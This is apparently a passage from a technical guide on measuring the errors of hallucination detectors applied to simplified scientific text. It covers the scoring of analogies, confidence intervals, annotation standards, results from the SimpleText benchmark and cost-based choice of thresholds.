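A detector is right to flag an analogy that makes a false literal claim, or a claim about the particular study or system that the source doesn't support. It is also right to flag an analogy if readers are likely to infer something false from the comparison that would affect what they do or what they believe about the main finding, and the text does nothing to prevent it. It should never flag an analogy just because the source doesn't mention the thing used for comparison.

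| Analogy | Result of the test | Is a flag deserved? |
|---|---|---|
| The Transformer is like a reader who sees the whole sentence at once (S3) | Both claims have support, and a short note can limit the rest | No |
| The Transformer is like a reader who takes one word at a time | Contradicts "without recurrence" | Yes |
| HERMES is like a swift messenger | The cited paper doesn't support the implied speed | Yes, because of "swift" |
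| A medicine is like a phone battery that needs charging when it runs low | Correctly suggests that the effect wears off, but could lead a patient to take an extra dose | Yes |

Clumsy or childish analogies need an editor, but they are not hallucinations unless they also mislead.

The HERMES case makes it difficult to count a detector's mistakes. The hybrid detector flagged a sentence with a real problem, the word "swift", but flagged it because of a name that was genuine. This is a success if we count flagged sentences, but a false positive if we consider the reason for the flag. Considering the reason is more useful to an editor, who would otherwise check the name, find it in the paper and leave "swift" in the text.

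## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's published scores come from other people's texts, and Argese and colleagues gave no error rates for the detectors they tried. Anyone using a detector on simplified text should therefore first measure its mistakes on a sample of that text. Analogies should be scored separately, because a detector can have a good overall score and still flag half of the good analogies.

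### A sample sorted by kind of statement

The statements should come from the texts the detector will check, or from texts the same model wrote for the same readers. Without seeing the detector's results, a person labels each statement as a restatement, an added explanation, a sound analogy, a misleading analogy or an invention. False additions and garbled restatements count as inventions here, though they could be separate categories in a larger sample. The detector should flag only misleading analogies and inventions.

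These results for 200 statements are illustrative:

| Kind of statement | Number | Flagged | Share flagged | Deserves a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | No |
| Added explanation | 30 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Sound analogy | 36 | 18 | 50% | No |
| Misleading analogy | 4 | 2 | 50% | Yes |
| Invention | 10 | 8 | 80% | Yes |

The detector gives the right verdict on 173 statements, an accuracy of 86.5%. A detector that never flagged anything would do better, at 93%, because 186 of the statements are acceptable. Only 10 of the 33 flags are right, a precision of 30%. The false-positive rate over all acceptable statements is 12%, but this figure combines different rates for restatements and analogies.

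With so few analogies, the 50% is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

> interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of statements, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is 34% to 66% for sound analogies and 0.5% to 5.9% for restatements, so the detector clearly does worse on analogies. For inventions it is 49% to 94%, so the detector might be missing half of them. For misleading analogies it is 15% to 85%, so the four examples give almost no information about the rate. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 examples.

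The formula also assumes that the statements are independent. If one story compares its subject to a recipe in six places, those six verdicts are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. A safer method is to draw whole stories at random with replacement, recalculate the rate, repeat both steps many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A tester may have to add analogies and inventions to get enough of them. This doesn't distort the rate for each kind, but it makes the precision look better than it will be in use. Suppose 1,000 statements from ordinary texts include 700 restatements, 240 added explanations, 45 sound analogies, 5 misleading ones and 10 inventions. At the rates in the table, the detector would produce about 69 flags, of which 10 or 11 would be right. The same detector's precision falls from 30% to 15%.

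### When the labels count additions as errors

Wrong labels make a test unreliable, and many labels come from programs. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects tests that use questions with short reference answers. They compare a faithfulness standard, which rejects any claim that the reference doesn't support, with a factual-correctness standard, which rejects only contradictions of the reference and false specific details. If the question is what colour the sky is and the reference is "blue", an answer that adds "a shade known as cerulean" fails the faithfulness standard but passes the factual-correctness standard.

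One annotator labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, looking things up when the reference was not enough to check a claim. Language models then judged the same answers with different prompts. When told to treat any unsupported claim as a hallucination, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 acceptable answers and missed only 4 hallucinations. With a second prompt that included the rule that a detail absent from the reference does not contradict it, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 76 answers and missed 47 hallucinations, so its total errors fell from 385 to 123.

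With Claude Opus 4.7, the number of wrong flags changed much less, from 84 to 54. The two models evidently interpreted the first prompt differently, although both were frontier models at the time. With the second prompt, a small model, Llama-3-8B, flagged too few answers, missing 117 of the 153 hallucinations in one set. A prompt that works with one judge therefore needs to be tested again with another.

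Valjakka and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a more detailed version of the first prompt with the same standard, and found no detectable improvement. Because the standard mattered more than the amount of instruction, someone writing a prompt for checking simplified text can focus on the standard, as long as the prompt still requires the source to support claims about the study itself.

The same problem affects the evidence for rewrite-consistency checks. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on short answers by asking GPT-4 whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. Valjakka and colleagues class this comparison as a faithfulness standard. On such a test, a detector could score worse for passing a correct answer with a true addition than for flagging it.

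### Taking the addition out

If a detector flags many sentences that contain analogies, the analogies may not be the cause, because those sentences may also be longer or vaguer than others. Valjakka and colleagues tested the effect of elaborations by removing them and running the judge again.

They started with 140 answers that two annotators had both accepted. GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to the part that answered the question, and could only delete words, so it had no chance to introduce new errors or smoother phrasing. People then checked the cuts without seeing the reference answers or the judge's verdicts, and rejected two. The average length of the remaining 138 answers fell from 48.4 words to 15.6. GPT-5-mini judged both versions of each answer in a fresh run, using the faithfulness prompt:

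| | Flagged after the cut | Not flagged after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged before** | 28 | 45 |
| **Not flagged before** | 4 | 61 |

Every flag in this table is a false positive. The false-positive rate fell from 52.9% (73 of 138) to 23.2% (32 of 138), a drop of 29.7 percentage points (95% interval 21.0 to 38.4). The cut corrected 45 verdicts and made 4 correct ones wrong.

The strength of the design is that each answer is compared with itself. The question, the reference and the topic stay the same, so they can't explain the change. Only the 49 answers whose verdict changed are informative about the effect. If the cut made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 4 is

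> p = 2 × [C(49, 0) + C(49, 1) + C(49, 2) + C(49, 3) + C(49, 4)] / 2⁴⁹ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

where C(49, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from 49. This is McNemar's exact test.

The result has two limits as evidence about simplified text. Some of the deleted material was chatter rather than explanation, such as a model's statement that it is an AI assistant and owns no possessions. The cut also removed two-thirds of the words, and a shorter answer gives a strict judge fewer claims to flag, regardless of their content. Deleting other material of the same length would have shown how much of the drop came from length alone.

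A similar test for analogies could go like this:

1. Collect passages containing analogies that two people have independently judged sound.
2. Delete the comparison from each passage, without adding or rewording anything.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the detector's verdicts confirm that the rest still means the same.
4. Run the detector on both versions with the same settings.
5. Count the passages that lose a flag and those that gain one.
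6. Repeat the test, deleting an ordinary clause of about the same length instead.

The comparison in S3 is easy to remove. Deleting "is like a reader who" leaves "It sees the whole sentence at once and looks hardest at the words that matter", which still has figurative verbs but no longer mentions a reader. If the detector doesn't flag this version, the comparison probably caused the original flag.

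Some rewrite-consistency checks compare a passage with fresh simplifications of its source. The tester should score the cut and uncut versions of the passage against the same set of simplifications. Otherwise, some verdicts will change only because the model wrote different simplifications the second time. Other checks rewrite the finished text, so they have to produce new rewrites for each version. For these, the tester should also run the uncut passages twice to see how many verdicts change without any edit.

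This test doesn't need a large sample if the effect is large. Suppose the detector flags 18 of 36 passages, and after the cut 14 of those 18 lose their flag and one previously unflagged passage gains one. A split of 14 to 1 has a p-value of about 0.001.

### Who decides what is an error

Early labeling schemes for simplified text counted every addition as an error. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) sorted errors into insertions, which add information absent from the original sentence, deletions, which leave out information from the original, and substitutions, which change its meaning. The paper relates these to precision, the share of the simplified sentence's content that is also in the original, and recall, the share of the original's content that the simplified sentence keeps. Adding background therefore lowers precision even when the background is useful.

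Vendeville and colleagues' scheme, which does not count important additions as errors, has 14 types of error in four groups: fluency, alignment (such as stray formatting or leaked prompts), information and simplification. Ten annotators applied it to machine-simplified sentences from scientific abstracts, producing 2,659 annotations. They found at least one error in 69%. The most common was the loss of important content (19.6%), followed by out-of-scope generation (15.7%), the scheme's label for an unimportant addition. Contradictions of the source made up 13.5%, and contradictions of general knowledge only 0.9%.

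However, the annotators often disagreed. Five of them labelled the same 104 sentences, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.34 on whether a sentence had any error, 0.26 on simplification errors and 0.02 on information errors, which is barely above chance. Eight of the sentences were duplicates. Two annotators gave both copies the same labels every time, but one did so only 56% of the time.

Part of the trouble may be the definitions. The published signs of overspecification, which replaces a broad term with a narrow one, duplicate those of its opposite, overgeneralisation. Whether an addition is useful or out of scope also depends on the reader. One example of an out-of-scope addition takes a sentence about autonomous vehicles and adds a long digression about an episode of a television series featuring KITT, a self-driving car. A short mention of KITT might be what some readers need. None of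 the 14 types is specifically for analogies, so annotators would have to decide whether each analogy is useful or out of scope.

Valjakka and colleagues got much better agreement, a kappa of 0.81 on 300 answers that a second annotator also labelled. Their annotators followed a written procedure in which they identified each specific claim, compared it with the reference, looked it up if necessary, and never marked it wrong merely because the reference didn't mention it. Short factual answers are easier to judge than simplified abstracts, so the procedure doesn't account for all of the difference, but it is still worth copying. A tester should have two people label part of the sample separately, calculate their agreement for each kind of statement, and settle the rules for analogies before labelling the rest.

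People testing a detector should also label statements one at a time. *Averaging Bias* examined four collections of summaries that people had labeled as either faithful or not. Strictly, one unsupported sentence should make a whole summary unfaithful, so the labels should follow the lowest sentence score. The paper had five language models score each sentence, then tested whether the human labels correlated better with the lowest score or with the average. On two of the collections, the average correlated better for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five, which is weak evidence.

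A manual review supports the idea more directly. It covered 78 sentences that all five models had objected to, each from a summary that people had labelled faithful. Of these, 61 were unfaithful to the source. The sample is small and was deliberately drawn from suspicious cases, so it doesn't give the overall rate of bad labels. But it shows that a label for a whole text can miss an invented detail. If 19 sentences of a simplified text are accurate and one mentions a made-up university, a person may well label the text faithful, and a detector that correctly flags the university will then appear to be wrong.

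### High scores on a lopsided test

The SimpleText competition at CLEF, a yearly European evaluation forum, offers tests on simplified scientific text itself. In 2025, one task was to find spurious sentences in entries from earlier years. The label came from the rule about unaligned words, under which about 90% of the sentences counted as spurious. This makes accuracy and F1 nearly useless, as the results for systems with access to the source show:

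| System | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every sentence spurious | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| DS@GT, sentence classifier alone | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| DS@GT, all components | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| DS@GT, entailment model alone | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| AIIRLab, trained comparison with the source | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) describes the DS@GT team's system. It combines a classifier trained on labelled sentences, a measure of similarity to the source, an entailment model and an LLM judge (Llama 3.3 70B). A small neural network turns their scores into a verdict. The classifier alone was as accurate as the whole system, even though it never sees the source. It could learn what sentences labelled spurious tend to look like, but it could not check whether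 the source supports a particular sentence.

The published results omit the false-positive rate, but it can be roughly calculated from the other figures. Of the 3,379 sentences, 3,033 were spurious and 346 were acceptable. With a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.97, the full system must have wrongly flagged about 220 of the acceptable sentences, or nearly two-thirds. An editor would find that rate intolerable, even though the system's overall accuracy is 91%.

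Vendeville and colleagues conclude in their overview of the task that systems can detect such sentences with high accuracy even without the source, though they concede that the imbalance may partly explain this. The imbalance probably explains most of the accuracy, since no system without the source had an AUROC above 0.70. With the source, the best systems reached 0.95 to 0.98. That is a real achievement, but the labels they predicted were based on matching words, and the test has no separate labels for sound analogies and inventions. The high scores therefore don't show that the systems can tell the two apart.

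In a second task, systems had to identify the type of error, and the human annotations served as the test set. The DS@GT system had the highest F1 for recognising sentences without errors, at 0.763, but scored only 0.301 for information errors and 0.374 for simplification errors. No system could have done very well on information errors, because the annotators agreed so little about them. The training data were also artificial, because the organisers used programs and language models to insert errors into good sentences.

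Vendeville and colleagues had earlier tried the four metrics in the MIRAGE library on the same annotated sentences. FactCC had an AUROC of 0.68 for finding sentences with any error. FEQA and QAGS scored 0.52 and 0.51, and FactAcc 0.44. BERTScore scored 0.23, but high similarity to the source usually goes with fewer errors, so the low score may mean only that nobody reversed the scale. Reversed, it would score 0.77, better than the others. A tester should check which end of a scale means "hallucination" before rejecting a detector.

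The test should also cover any step that follows a flag. Marturi and Elwazzan had Llama revise simplified texts to remove anything the source did not support. The organisers counted extra content left at the end of each output after everything in the source was matched. For one DS@GT system, the revision raised the count from 206 to 477 out of 9,160 sentences. For another that worked on whole documents, it lowered the count from 538 to 504 out of 666. The count is an imperfect proxy for unsupported content, but a step meant to remove such content may add some.

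Condrey lists leaked instructions and generation failures alongside ungrounded additions among the error types in the 2026 competition. A detector could therefore get a good overall score by catching leaked instructions, which any reader would notice, while doing poorly on plausible false claims.

### Scores from another task

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared detectors with human labels on five sets of dialogue and question answering. Most did well on some sets and badly on others:

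| Detector | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Q², which asks questions about the text | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| A combination of five detectors | 0.96 | 0.42 |

(The figures for Critic and GPT-4 are weighted F1 scores and the others are AUC-PRs. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both.)

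Critic did worst on a set of dialogues, the kind of text it was built for, so a detector may do poorly even on a task similar to its original one. The combination had both the best and the worst result in the table, while GPT-4's results varied least. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and a current judge may transfer better, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 differed under the same prompt, which is a reason to check. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that two metrics labelled every response in two of the dialogue sets a hallucination. Because most of those responses were hallucinations, the metrics still agreed with far better detectors most of the time.

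None of these sets contains simplified text. Someone also can't choose a detector by comparing scores from different papers, because a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium*. Two scores are comparable only if their benchmarks have similar texts, define errors the same way, and count them in the same units.

Their own experiment shows how much a detector's score can depend on the rule for matching marks. They took 376 cases in which one annotator had marked a phrase inside a longer stretch that other annotators had marked as hallucinated. When they treated the shorter mark as a detector's output, it scored 0.03 if the boundaries had to match exactly, 0.61 if the score measured shared characters, and 1.00 if the shorter mark only had to lie inside the longer one.

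The last rule gives full credit even if only one flagged character falls inside the correct span. It could count the misplaced flag on the HERMES sentence as a success, so a test on analogies should also record the reason for each flag.

### Choosing the threshold

The labelled sample can also set the threshold. The best one has the lowest total cost:

> total cost = (cost of a miss × problems missed) + (cost of a false flag × good statements flagged)

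Suppose that the detector in the example with 200 statements was a rewrite-consistency check with five versions, and that it flagged anything missing from at least three. The tester can recount the results at the other possible thresholds. If a deleted explanation costs 1, these are the total costs when a missed problem costs 1, 10 or 50. The counts are again illustrative:

| Flag if missing from | Problems missed (of 14) | Good statements flagged (of 186) | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 50 |
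|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 versions | 2 | 48 | 50 | 68 | **148** |
| At least 3 versions | 4 | 23 | 27 | **63** | 223 |
| At least 4 versions | 6 | 12 | 18 | 72 | 312 |
| All 5 versions | 9 | 4 | **13** | 94 | 454 |

For a light story about a research paper, where a missed error does little more harm than a lost explanation, the check should flag only what is missing from every version. Even then it does only slightly better than having no detector, where the harm would be 14. If the harm of a miss is set at 50, the lowest threshold is best. Above about 69, flagging everything does less harm, which in practice means having a person read the whole text.

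If an editor reviews the flagged sentences instead of a program deleting them, false flags do less harm, so a lower threshold can be reasonable for the same text.

The best threshold in the table is uncertain because, when a miss counts as 10, the totals for two and three versions differ by only 5, so one more or one fewer missed problem could reverse their order. A threshold also tends to perform better on the sample used to choose it. Valjakka and colleagues chose a threshold for ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, using one model's answers. Its agreement with the human labels on those same answers was a kappa of 0.403, compared with 0.353 when they chose the threshold on two-thirds of the answers and tested it on the rest. The best threshold was 0.06 or 0.07 for two of the models and 0.03 for the third, which wrote longer answers. A tester should choose the threshold on one part of the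 sample, measure the results on another, and repeat this when a different model starts writing the texts.

No single threshold suits both analogies and other statements in this example. At three versions, sound analogies account for 18 of the 23 false flags. If the checker sends all 40 analogies to a person who tests what each one implies, 13 flags remain, 8 of them for inventions, and precision rises from 30% to 62%. The person might also catch the two misleading analogies that the detector missed. Reviewing the 40 analogies would take an hour and twenty minutes at two minutes each.
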